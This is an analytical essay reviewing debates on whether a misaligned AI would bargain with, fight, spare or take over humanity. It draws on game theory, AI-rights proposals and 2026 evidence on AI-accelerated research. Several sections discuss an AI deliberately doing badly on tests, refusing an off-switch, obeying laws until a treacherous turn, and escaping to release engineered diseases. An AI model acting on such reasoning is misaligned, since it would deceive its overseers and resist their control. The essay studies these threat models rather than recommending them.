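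Goldstein thinks a mistake of this kind is especially likely between humans and AI. Scores on a multiple-choice test don't translate into a chance of winning a war, and there has never been a war between humans and AI to learn from. AI systems also have an unusual mix of strengths and weaknesses, and may behave differently in a war than in tests. Uncertainty alone need not cause a war, because both sides could be equally unsure. But they may analyse the same evidence differently, and people who think of AI as a docile tool may assume that humans can't lose.

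Each side also has a reason to bluff. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, which concerns AI with broadly human abilities, Clifton points out that an agent may be unable to reveal its strength without losing it. For example, an AI might know of a software flaw that would let it shut down a power grid. Engineers might not believe the threat unless the AI described the flaw, but if it did, they would fix it.

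Clifton suggests that AIs could ease this problem by making copies of themselves for the other side to inspect. Human developers already have copies of their own models and can test them as often as they like. However, they can't reliably read a model's intentions, and a model that expects a conflict has a reason to deliberately do badly on important tests.

### When the AI is getting stronger

War can also break out when both sides agree on the odds and the likely losses. Suppose they are dividing something worth 100, each would lose 10 by fighting, and the AI's chance of winning is 60% today but will soon rise to 90%. The AI will then expect 80 from war, so humans can hope for at most 20 from any later deal, compared with the 30 they expect from fighting now.

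The AI might try to prevent this by permanently offering humans 35 units. That would leave it with 65, so both sides would prefer the offer to war today. But once its chance of winning reached 90%, it could get 80 by fighting, and humans would have no reason to believe it would settle for 65. Israel faced a similar problem in 1981, when it bombed an Iraqi reactor to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons.

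Smaller changes are less dangerous. If the AI's chance were going to rise only to 75%, humans could get up to 35 later, which is better than 30 now. In this example, the rise must be more than 20 percentage points before attacking early is clearly better. A slow rise also gives the AI time to make generous concessions to humans along the way. Goldstein reports a later argument by Fearon that rational opponents can often avoid war if power shifts gradually, but worries that AI will improve too suddenly for this. Larger models sometimes gain abilities abruptly, and AI that speeds up its own development could pull ahead very quickly.

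Some bargains would change who is likely to win a war. Goldstein's example is an off-switch. Suppose humans offer the AI 60 units if it accepts a reliable switch. With the switch in place, its chance of winning a later war might be only 10%, and humans would never again need to give it more than 20 units. It can expect 50 if it fights now instead, so it should refuse. The same problem affects any agreement about whether an AI may improve itself, because even a limited right to do so would make it somewhat stronger.

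Making war more destructive for both sides helps with both disagreements about who would win and shifts in power. If each side expected to lose 20 by fighting instead of 10, an AI that believed it had a 70% chance of winning would accept 50, and humans who put its chance at 40% would give it up to 60. One of Salib and Goldstein's suggestions, a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips after an AI attack, follows this logic. It might deter an AI that needed those chips, but it would make the war more destructive if deterrence failed.

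### Why a war might have no limits

Even enemies at war often prefer to limit the fighting. In an example from Goldstein, each side values a limited war at 0.4 and a total war at 0.1. A side that escalates while its opponent holds back gets 0.3, so each side does best by holding back if it trusts the other to do the same.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that opponents often restrain a war without an explicit agreement by settling on limits that stand out to both, which he called focal points. For example, people who are offered a prize if they all pick the same positive number, without talking, tend to choose 1. In war, focal points include a shoreline and the boundary between conventional and nuclear weapons. These limits last partly because each side can answer a violation in kind, so a government that bombs enemy cities puts its own cities at risk.

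An AI may have no cities, civilians or territory, and a virus that kills people won't harm it, so it would gain nothing from a mutual ban on biological weapons. Its computers may also be inside human cities, where people couldn't bomb them without killing the people who live there. So even a war that the AI lost might cause mass death.

Goldstein suggests making the two sides more alike. Governments could give AIs their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, or publish a list pairing each human city with a group of computers they would destroy if AIs attacked that city. The list would deter an AI only if it valued those computers, and an AI with many copies elsewhere might not.

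Two sides can also fail to coordinate their demands before any fighting starts. In the 100-unit example, the AI might bind itself never to accept less than 65, while humans bind themselves never to accept less than 45. Either demand alone would leave the other side better off than war, but together they come to 110. Clifton thinks AI may become better than people at making binding commitments, for example by building a successor whose goal is to keep a treaty. That would make promises easier to trust, but it could also make incompatible commitments like these more likely.

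### Who are "humans" and "AIs"?

Both models treat humanity as one player and AI as another. Salib and Goldstein defend this simplification on the grounds that studies of war routinely treat whole countries as single players. They add that a million copies of one AI with identical goals might act as a single player if they could coordinate.

This is more convincing for the copies than for humanity. A company that replaces its AI keeps the benefits, while everyone shares the danger if the AI fights back. The company may therefore start a conflict that humanity as a whole would rather avoid. Salib and Goldstein think law can help, because judges, police and soldiers mostly follow it even when they would have decided differently. But a country's laws stop at its borders, so an AI with full legal rights in one country might still fear that a company in another would build a rival. Peace could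 therefore require an agreement between governments that don't trust one another either.

AIs may be just as divided, which could make a takeover harder. Goldstein answers that AIs could still fight without a government, as rebels often do, and that weak states would be especially vulnerable. They might also organise gradually, starting with strikes and shared funds and later creating their own police. Many small conflicts would be less likely to end in AI takeover than one united war, but they would also be harder to settle, because no one could sign a peace agreement for every AI.

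### Would trade still be worth it?

Salib and Goldstein use the economic idea of comparative advantage to argue that people could still have something to sell even if AI can do everything better. They imagine a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant needs a full hour and charges $300. The lawyer still hires the accountant, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost earnings.

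An AI could be in the lawyer's position if it was short of computer chips. Suppose it wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible. Controlling a robot to repair its servers would use chips that could be finding primes, so it might get people to do the repairs instead. People don't need advanced chips to live, and the AI could offer them something it can easily provide in return, such as a vaccine formula. A smarter AI might gain even more from this trade, because its chips would be doing more valuable work.

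The argument fails if the AI is short of something people also need. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that an AI short of energy would do better to take the power supply and let people starve. They hope a very capable AI would solve such shortages, perhaps by developing fusion power.

The theory of comparative advantage also doesn't predict how much people would earn. American horses could still pull carts, but their work stopped being worth the cost of keeping them. Trade would keep the peace only if the AI gained more from it than it could from conquest, which would include the land and energy people use and the forced labour of any survivors. Comparative advantage is therefore a good reason to expect *some* trade with a much more capable AI, but a weaker reason to expect enough trade to prevent war.

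Salib and Goldstein note that their peaceful result holds only if the number of deals is not fixed in advance. If both sides could see roughly when human work would become worthless, people would have a reason to attack before then, while they still had a chance of winning.

### Deals that last until the AI can break them

Legal rights might let an AI take over without help sooner, because it could use its earnings to buy computers, weapons or political influence. Bengio and colleagues expect an AI to break its deals once it can take over alone.

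Salib and Goldstein reply that a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack anyway, so at worst the rights delay the war. They concede that the delay could make the war harder for humans to win, but only if the AI became so strong that it would lose little by fighting and gain nothing from trade.

This reply depends heavily on war being almost certain if the AI has no rights. Suppose humans would win half of the wars fought now but only a tenth of those fought after the AI had grown rich. If war is certain without rights, granting them makes human defeat less likely if it cuts the chance of war below about 56%. If the chance of war without rights is only 20%, it must fall below about 11%. Someone who thinks the self-defence argument is weak therefore has less reason to support the proposal.

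Salib and Goldstein would combine rights with duties to keep AI from growing too strong. AIs would have to disclose how they used their computing power, and could not buy weapons or improve themselves without human oversight. They would have no general right to privacy or to copy themselves. Fines could deter an AI that owned property. The size of a fine could depend on how much the violation helped the AI gain power, rather than on the harm it had done so far.

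These duties would be useful, but a limit on self-improvement would affect who would win a later war, and Goldstein considers such bargains unusually hard to strike. An AI might accept the limit while weak and evade it later. Human regulators would need to detect the evasion while they could still punish it.

### Peace without human control

Salib and Goldstein expect most AI to have only moderate power for a long time, during which compromise would be worthwhile. Some people think it could remain worthwhile even after AI becomes much more capable than humans. An AI that can grow rich by selling its work has little need to risk a war. It also has reasons to support secure property rights, since a newer model may make it obsolete too. Similarly, pensioners keep their savings partly because younger people will want the same protection when they grow old.

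*Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) argues that legal freedom would give misaligned AIs less reason to deceive people, because they could pursue their goals openly. However, AIs could obey the law for years as the first stage of a treacherous turn. They might also protect one another's property but not humans', just as many human societies have failed to protect the property of outsiders.

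Gradual progress doesn't necessarily leave people in charge. In the 100-unit example, an AI whose chance of winning rose slowly from 60% to 90% could bargain for a larger share at each step, and humans might accept every time because fighting would be worse. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* uses the term "peaceful human disempowerment" for a future in which humanity loses much of its relative wealth and influence without major violence. People in that future would keep their legal rights and might be far richer than they are today. Whether they still shared power with AI would depend on their ability to impose losses on AIs that took those rights away.

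## Indifference, and the cost of keeping humans alive

Bargaining protects people only while they have something to offer an AI or some way to hurt it. An AI far stronger than humanity might not need people, fear them, or care about their welfare.

Some people predict that an indifferent AI will leave us alone, because it has no reason to bother with us and the solar system is full of unused matter and energy. Others predict that its projects will kill us, because it has no reason to prevent that. Indifference is compatible with both outcomes. An indifferent AI that only wanted to play chess on one computer would be harmless, but one that wanted as many computers as possible would eventually want the land we live on.

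### Deaths as a side effect

An indifferent AI could kill everyone through ordinary industry, by running so many factories that their heat makes Earth uninhabitable. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, modelled Earth-like planets whose energy use grows exponentially. With growth of about 1% a year, such a planet stops being habitable within about 1,000 years, whether the energy comes from its star or from nuclear and fossil fuels.

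A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts. If that grew by 1% a year for a thousand years, it would increase 21,000-fold, to more than twice the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI whose factories could build more factories might grow much faster. If energy use doubled every year from today's level, it would reach the same point in a little over 14 years. People would be in serious trouble after nine years, when waste heat would equal about a tenth of the sunlight Earth absorbs. That would warm the planet by about 6°C, before counting further warming from melting ice and extra water vapour.

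Machines also don't need clean air or water, and metal lasts longer without oxygen around it. Christiano thinks wrecking the climate through rapid industrial growth is a more plausible and more important danger than anything an AI might do to the Sun. It takes no exotic technology, and the AI doesn't have to decide anything about humans.

An AI could also use living things as fuel. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares says from memory that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. That is about right for land. All living things together hold very roughly as much energy as humanity uses in 30 years, which could be useful to an AI that had only just taken over. But the Sun gives off that much in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. Soares replies that an indifferent AI doesn't have to choose between the Sun and the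 biosphere, and will take the biosphere too if it yields more energy than it takes to collect. This is true, but almost any reason to leave living things alone could outweigh such a small gain.

The Sun is a much bigger resource. As *On Eating the Sun* points out, it contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth, and the next-nearest star is about 4.25 light-years away. An AI could surround the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement known as a Dyson sphere, and Earth would then freeze even if the AI never touched it. So humans could still die if an AI mined asteroids instead of Earth, because it might also take the sunlight.

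### Goals that would use up the Earth

All of this assumes the AI has a goal that needs a great deal of matter or energy. The clearest case is an open-ended goal, such as making paper clips, which an AI can always serve a little better with more resources. An AI that cares only about its own survival, or about finishing some enormous but limited task, gains very little from one more planet. Some AIs might dislike change and not want rapid industrial growth, though Redwood Research's notes on takeover deaths warn that their other activities could still kill people.

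The location of the resources an AI wants also matters. Christiano mentions an AI that wants to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre, for which all the asteroids in the solar system would be no substitute.

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, argues that we should expect AIs to have open-ended goals. If an AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would call it a failure and build another. Companies also want AI that can cure cancer, and training on increasingly hard problems produces systems that don't give up easily. Even a lazy AI might build a hard-working successor to save itself effort. Training may also leave an AI with a hundred different desires, and if just one is open-ended, the AI can always satisfy that desire a little better by using more energy.

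The point about developers is good, because they do keep replacing systems that don't do enough. The point about persistence is weaker, because a system can work extremely hard on a task and still stop when the task ends. Yudkowsky's own example, the chess program Stockfish, contests every pawn but has no use for more pawns once the game is over. The point about a hundred desires is harder to dismiss, although a mind with that many desires is also more likely to end up with one that favours people.

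Redwood Research points out in its notes that if several AIs share power, rapid growth would go ahead even if only some of them wanted it, unless the others reached an agreement with them or fought them.

### What it would cost to spare people

An AI would have to give up some share of its other goals to keep people alive. Greenblatt, in the notes for Redwood Research, thinks sparing humans would probably delay an AI's industrial growth by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He puts the loss at well under a billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually reach. Christiano also guesses the delay would be closer to a month than a year, and thinks killing people would gain an AI between a trillionth and a billionth more resources. He adds that the delay would be hours or days if AI develops as suddenly as MIRI expects.

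Neither shows a calculation, but cosmology offers a check. Because space is expanding, distant galaxies are moving permanently out of reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates how much of the universe a spacefaring civilization could ever affect. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, quotes Ord's figure that each year of delay loses three galaxies, or about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe. A month's delay would then lose one part in 60 billion, well under Greenblatt's limit.

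The cost also depends on how much the AI preserves:

| What the AI preserves | What it gives up | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human minds, copied onto computers | A little computing power | About a trillionth of long-run resources, perhaps less |
| Living people, possibly in shelters | Probably less than a month of growth | Well under a billionth |
| An Earth without catastrophic damage | More than shelters would cost | Probably still under a billionth |
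| Earth's sunlight, while it captures the rest | The light that falls on Earth | About half a billionth of the Sun's output |

The first three estimates are Greenblatt's. The last is Yudkowsky's, who compared the area of Earth's disc with that of a sphere around the Sun at Earth's distance. It is a share of one star's output, so it would be negligible to an AI with billions of galaxies to collect. For an AI that planned to stay in the solar system, it could be the largest lasting loss from sparing us.

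These figures assume that the AI cares as much about resources it gets in a billion years as about those it gets now, and that nobody else is taking those resources. Matolcsi thinks that any expanding alien civilization is probably at least 100 million light-years away, and that a year's delay would then lose the AI at most one part in 100 million of the resources. If aliens surrounded us at exactly that distance and spread as fast as the AI, the loss would be closer to one part in 30 million. A month's delay would then lose it more than two billionths, which is over Greenblatt's limit but still tiny.

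The one-month figure is the least certain number, because nobody knows how an AI would build its first factories. It might build them on Mars. It might also want time to think before sending out probes it could never call back, in which case it might lose almost nothing by leaving Earth alone while it thought.

### A small share can still be a high price

A reader of Redwood Research's notes imagines an AI that loses one point for every person it kills and gains 1,000 points for every star it can use. If it killed eight billion people, it would lose eight billion points, as many as it would gain from eight million stars. The reader expects this AI to slow its expansion to keep us alive, but to give us nothing more.

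This AI would certainly give up the solar system to keep humans alive. But on Ord's figures, a month's delay loses a quarter of a galaxy, or more than ten billion stars, and this AI would wait less than half an hour. It would wait a whole month only if it valued each human life more than a star.

So whether sparing people is a small sacrifice depends on how the AI makes decisions. If it sets aside a small share of everything it owns for minor causes, as many governments and rich people do, a billionth of its resources is negligible. If it puts a fixed value on each life and compares the total with what it could do with the stars, the same billionth may be far too much. Most of the optimistic arguments seem to be about the first kind of AI.

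### Would a misaligned AI care slightly?

Christiano argues that most societies would happily spend much more than a trillionth of their resources (about $100 a year for the whole world) on things such as protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well, and respecting culturally important gods they are fairly sure don't exist. If minds like ours care a little about so many things, an AI might too.

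He expects AI preferences to be messy because training is messy. An AI will also have dealt with people, who created it and looked like important actors in its world, and he sees many ways it might come to care about them a little. He knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that it wouldn't. Another commenter under Soares's post suggests that an AI that had learned from human culture might respect the boundaries of any beings that already existed. It could do this without being fond of humans, and even if it saw no reason to create them where there were none.

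Yudkowsky argues that an AI wouldn't necessarily leave humans the sunlight they need just because it could easily spare it. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, had about $170 billion, and $77 is about the same share of that fortune as Earth receives of the Sun's light. Arnault can easily afford $77, but that doesn't mean he will give it to you. Even if he spent his whole fortune on random things at $77 each, he could buy only about two billion of them, far fewer than the number of possible things.

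Several readers disliked the example because Arnault has given large sums to charity. Others pointed out that humans would be asking to keep something they already have, and that Arnault might well pay $77 to save an entire alien species. One reader answered that a superintelligence might also face requests from many earlier AI systems, each with as good a claim to a planet as humans have.

Yudkowsky's argument is right about an AI that is fully indifferent. Arnault can afford to give away $77, but whether he does depends on what he wants. Christiano's argument is about what an AI would want, so the $77 example doesn't answer it. Yudkowsky acknowledges this, saying he was answering people who rely on the size of the solar system alone. He adds that an AI that wanted to keep us alive wouldn't need a large solar system to do it.

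Soares disputes Christiano's premise. He thinks that making an AI care about people even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem, if that concern has to last after the AI becomes extremely capable and reflects on its values. The difficulty is in getting the AI to care about the right thing, not in how much it cares, and "humans, living in a way they would accept" is a complicated thing to specify. A less capable AI might have a rough preference about humans that keeps them alive and well only because it can't yet find anything that satisfies the preference better. A superintelligence could search much more widely and might find such an alternative.

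A reader of Redwood Research's notes adds that a takeover would be evidence of what the AI cares about. If developers had managed to give it real concern for people, it probably wouldn't have taken over, so the AIs that do take over are likely to be the ones whose training went badly wrong. This should somewhat lower hopes that such an AI would keep humans alive. Still, an AI would have to care about people far more to leave them in charge than to give up a billionth of the universe for them, and it could easily care enough to do only the latter.

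The two sides disagree less than they seem to. When Christiano pressed him, Soares said he thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something *like* humans. He doubts that this would keep actual humans alive. Messy training is a good reason to expect an AI to have some preference involving people, but a weaker reason to expect that people would survive the AI acting on it.

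### Payment from other civilizations

An AI that doesn't care about people might still spare them if somebody paid it to. In the simplest version of this argument, an AI spreading through space may eventually meet alien civilizations, some of which might want to buy living humans or scans of human brains. Soares finds the sale of scans plausible. But selling scans wouldn't give an AI a reason to keep people alive after scanning their brains.

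Matolcsi defends a stranger version, in which the buyer and the AI never meet. Suppose a civilization like ours builds a safe superintelligence and spreads across a large part of the universe. It then uses a little of its wealth to simulate worlds that are about to build AI. When a misaligned AI takes over one of these simulated worlds, the civilization watches what it does. If the AI commits to leaving the humans free and unharmed for at least a billion years, the civilization gives it ten real planets. If the AI harms them, or tries to find out whether it is in a simulation before committing, it can expect at most a computer to run on.

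Suppose a misaligned AI takes over our world. It can't tell whether this is the real world or one of the simulations. If it wants paper clips and spares people, it gives up one planet if the world is real and gains ten if it is in a simulation. Sparing them is the better choice if it thinks there is more than a one-in-eleven chance that it is in a simulation. If sparing people would also delay the AI, Matolcsi would raise the reward enough to make up for the delay.

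Philosophers call this kind of arrangement acausal trade, because the two sides can't communicate and each acts on a prediction of what the other will do. The civilization gives up planets in its own world so that AIs spare people in other worlds. Those worlds might be other branches of reality that some interpretations of quantum mechanics describe.

Soares doubts that the successful civilizations would have enough resources to do it. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of building AI safely may only be uncertain about the outcome, which doesn't imply that 20% of the branches starting from today succeed. Nearly all of them might fail, and the few that succeed would then have to provide resources for an enormous number that failed.

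How much this matters depends on what fraction of worlds succeed. If sparing people delays an AI by a month, the AI loses a quarter of a galaxy, and successful worlds have to make up that loss for each failed world. If one world in 1,000 succeeds, each success has to compensate for about 1,000 failures, which takes 250 of its roughly 15 billion galaxies. If only one in a billion succeeds, it takes 250 million galaxies, or nearly 2% of everything the successful world has. Soares also considers the possibility that success was as unlikely as winning 75 coin tosses in a row. There would then be about 40 billion trillion failures for each success, and the survivors could hardly offer one star for each failed world even if they gave up everything they owned.

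Matolcsi replies that the payer could be a civilization whose history split from ours 200 years ago, when the outcome was still open. Soares answers that such a civilization would have many more failed worlds to rescue and no special reason to choose ours. Other AIs might outbid it, as when an AI that wanted staples offered to make some paper clips in its own world in return for staples in this one. Soares suspects that the survivors would rather spend their wealth at home anyway.

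A commenter questions whether anyone would keep the promise, comparing it to a child vowing to spend all his adult wages on comic books. Matolcsi concedes that nothing can bind people in the far future, but says he would probably keep his word.

The proposal is worth considering, and Soares doesn't rule it out. He objects to calling it a way for us to save ourselves, because we would be relying on the charity of strangers. It also depends on the AI taking the simulation argument seriously, which many clever people don't. It would do little to protect people during the takeover, since Matolcsi admits that an AI in a hurry would care more about winning than about the planets it would lose for killing people along the way.

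### When slight concern isn't enough

An AI that cared about people a little might still kill them if it were impatient. If it discounted the future by 1% a year, waiting a month would lose it about one part in 1,200 of what it valued, roughly 50 million times the loss from Ord's disappearing galaxies. Redwood Research adds in its notes that most kinds of impatience also make takeover less likely. An impatient AI has less to gain from a long effort to control the universe and more reason to accept a deal from people today.

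An AI competing with other AIs would lose even more by sparing people. Suppose two equal AIs are racing to build industry, and each doubles in size every month. If one pauses for a month to protect people and the other doesn't, the first ends up with a third of the total instead of half. A lone AI would lose almost nothing from the same pause. The two AIs could avoid the loss by agreeing to slow down together. But as one commenter under Soares's post points out, AIs that are good at making agreements with each other could also divide up the solar system and leave humans out of the deal.

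An AI that would rather keep humans alive might still never get round to it. Greenblatt observes in Redwood Research's notes that people and organizations are terrible at acting on small, easy priorities that have little to do with their main work. Most people would rather give the foreign coins in their kitchen drawer to charity than keep them, but the coins stay there for years. People on an overheating planet would not survive a delay that long. Greenblatt thinks an AI running a huge industrial expansion might do better, and he considers this kind of failure plausible but unlikely.

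Concern for people can also go to the wrong people, or to things that aren't people. Soares compares an AI that cares slightly about humans with humans who decide to preserve the environment. They might want to remove the suffering of wild animals, or change the environment to suit their own taste, until it was no longer really the original. An AI that "preserved" humanity in the same way might replace us with something it liked better, which Soares doesn't count as survival.

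Some kinds of concern would be worse than indifference. Humans feature heavily in AI training, so an AI might come to want something specific from them, such as a particular change to their minds. It might also hurt people to pressure someone else who cares about them. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post complains that people who hope for a slightly caring AI rarely mention outcomes worse than death. Greenblatt thinks such motives are unlikely, partly because an AI that reflected on its values would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the people now alive. But the same reflection might also lead an AI to stop caring whether those people survive.

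### What survival might look like

An AI that cared slightly about humans would probably satisfy that concern in whatever way used the fewest resources. If it would give up more than a trillionth of its resources to keep people alive, but not as much as shelters would require, it might copy their minds onto computers and let their bodies die. Many people would call that death. If it cared a little more, it might keep them in shelters on a ruined Earth, and if it cared a little more still, it might leave the planet habitable.

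Soares doesn't rule out a small future for humanity on an asteroid that the AI has turned into a computer, in an alien zoo, or perhaps even around a star of its own. He hasn't tried hard to work out which is most likely, because he cares most about the rest of the universe, which humanity would lose in every case. Shulman, who argued with him in the comments, thinks most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed. He also expects that people could have more than a low-technology life confined to the solar system, since providing it would take very little of the AI's resources. A billionth of the reachable universe is about 15 galaxies, or roughly a hundred stars for every person now alive.

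Matolcsi asks for less. In his version, people stay on Earth, have children and live their lives, while the AI prevents them from building another AI or wiping themselves out. He would give the full ten planets for this, but only two for a future in which people survive as copies on a computer. People in this scenario would still be disempowered on Earth, however good their lives were.

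## Ways a misaligned AI might never take over

What an AI would lose by sparing people matters only once it has taken over. The sixth premise of the self-defence argument is that a misaligned AI could succeed against people, and many who accept the rest of the argument doubt this.

### Takeoff and takeover

Some of the doubts are about AI takeoff rather than takeover. A takeoff is a rapid rise in AI ability, usually caused by AI speeding up its own development. Takeoff and takeover can each happen without the other.

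Suppose a company's AI goes from the level of a good programmer to far beyond any human expert in six months. This takeoff would not lead to a takeover if the AI reliably did what people intend, or if it were misaligned but rival companies had equally strong systems that would stop it.

AI could take over without a rapid jump in its abilities (a "takeoff"). Suppose AI takes thirty years to match a good human expert at everything. Along the way, governments and companies put it in charge of power grids, banks and weapons because it costs less than staff. Millions of copies could then act together to seize the systems they already run.

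In the interview *The 4 most likely ways for AI to take over* (2025), Greenblatt describes a faster route to takeover to Rob Wiblin. An AI escapes, builds up an industrial base run by robots or by loyal or enslaved humans, and then releases engineered diseases that kill almost everyone else. He thinks AIs could in principle do this even if they were only about as capable as humans, as long as they were fast and extremely well coordinated. Humans don't do it because they don't want to, and because large conspiracies have to recruit people who may talk.

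So evidence that AI will improve slowly would not refute the sixth premise, but it would be good news, because people would have more time to notice a problem and rivals more time to catch up.

### The case against a rapid takeoff

Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) disputes the idea that a self-improving AI would improve faster and faster until it left humans far behind. One of his objections is that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. By the 2010s, it took about 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the density of computer chips as it had in the early 1970s.

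A self-improving AI gets better at research while the remaining problems get harder. Suppose the first doubling of its ability takes a year, and each doubling lets it do research twice as fast. What happens next depends on how much more research each doubling needs than the one before:

| Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time for the second doubling | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
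|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 9 months | Under a month | Just under 4 years |
| Twice as much | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 3 times as much | 18 months | 38 years | 113 years |

Ten doublings make the AI about a thousand times more able, so whether the example leads to an explosion or slow progress depends on this one number. Oddly, the chip figures support an explosion. An 18-fold rise in research over about twenty doublings means that each doubling took only about 15% more research than the last. But Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady gains at tasks such as chess. If so, doubling the power of the chips would not come close to doubling the speed of research, and the example would greatly overstate how fast the AI could improve.

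Greenblatt also expects bottlenecks. If AI made four-fifths of a research project instantaneous but the last fifth took as long as before, the project would go only five times faster. He thinks the most likely bottleneck is computing power, because brilliant AI researchers would have to wait for experiments on the same limited set of chips. His median guess in early 2025 was that full automation would make progress about 20 times faster for a few months or years. He also saw about a one-in-four chance that progress would be barely faster than before, or worse.

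The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even rapid progress in the laboratory would change the world slowly. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because their owners had to redesign them around electric motors. Hospitals and power companies have even more reason to adopt AI slowly and carefully. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. People today are much more powerful than their ancestors of 10,000 years ago, mostly because of technology rather than better brains. So a very clever AI might have little power unless people gave it some, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to do that only after it has proved reliable in less important work.

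A patient misaligned AI would also do less important work reliably, as Bostrom's treacherous turn predicts. Slow adoption protects hospitals better than it protects the AI company, which gives its models access to its own computers first. Kraus makes the point about power more practically. The AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story has to steal a copy of itself and get into biological laboratories, and he argues that better security could make both harder. He also doubts that a moderately superhuman AI could quickly invent something like microscopic self-replicating factories. These are good reasons to think takeover would be difficult, but the first depends on companies and laboratories improving their security.

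### The evidence of 2026

AI companies have adopted their own products very quickly. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, gives figures on this. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means roughly that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while people only supervised. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

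Anthropic produced the figure by listing about 15,000 tasks from its July records, then using Claude to investigate how much of each kind of work AI did and to grade the answers. The 26% is a share of work, not an increase in speed. If that share took no time and everything else went at its old pace, research would be only about 35% faster.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives more direct evidence about speed. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.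 The estimate was 1.9 times on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark score (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers.

AI progress can speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that scores began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. But METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so the newer acceleration is in addition to that one. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

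Outsiders can't check all of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The public evidence is weaker. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out.

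Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers' work by much more. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Overall progress comes partly from bigger training runs, so for AI to double it, software must improve two to three times as fast. Software improvements depend on both experiments and researchers' work. If the two are about equally important, the work must speed up by the square of the software speed-up, which is four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra puts the speed-up needed by now at about ten times, with a lot of uncertainty.

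Other estimates differ widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers working five times as fast would be enough to double progress. It interprets another group's forecasting model as implying about eight times, and an earlier statement by Anthropic as implying about forty.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Yet The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities in an interview published on 29 November.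 Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that he did not claim that the process runs on its own.

Both statements could be true. Google released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks, but releasing models more often is different from improving them faster. AI could also be doing a lot to keep progress steady as the problems get harder. The October report is better evidence than an interview because it relied on measurements, although it can't cover anything that changed in November.

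Returns therefore seem to be diminishing, since Cotra estimates that speeding up researchers tenfold only doubled the pace of progress. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. A doubling is still far from a takeoff, because five years of progress would still take two and a half. Cotra's simplest extrapolation, which reaches superintelligence within a year, requires each gain to bring the next one sooner, as in the first row of the table. According to Globaia, METR also found that AI was mainly helping researchers and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself.

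### AIs that never try

Some AI systems may be capable of a takeover but lack the goals for one. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, by Cohen and Hutter, makes this argument about systems trained only to imitate people. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they did, so an AI that did both would be a terrible imitation of a person. Cohen and Hutter also respond to six counterarguments, most of which depend on some part of the system developing its own goals and taking control of the rest. They find each of these scenarios implausible.

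A commenter on the paper objects that no human has taken over the world because none was able to. We therefore can't learn from history what a person would do with that ability, and some people would surely use it. This is a good reason to doubt that imitating humans would make an AI less likely to rule people, but imitation should still make it less likely to exterminate them, because even a tyrant usually wants subjects.

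Developers train models to imitate human writing, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at a task whether or not a person would have done it that way. Cohen and Hutter consider long-term planners trained like this dangerous and want regulators to restrict them. Epoch AI links the acceleration of 2024 partly to a growing focus on reinforcement learning, so the industry has been moving away from pure imitation, the design that Cohen and Hutter think is safe.

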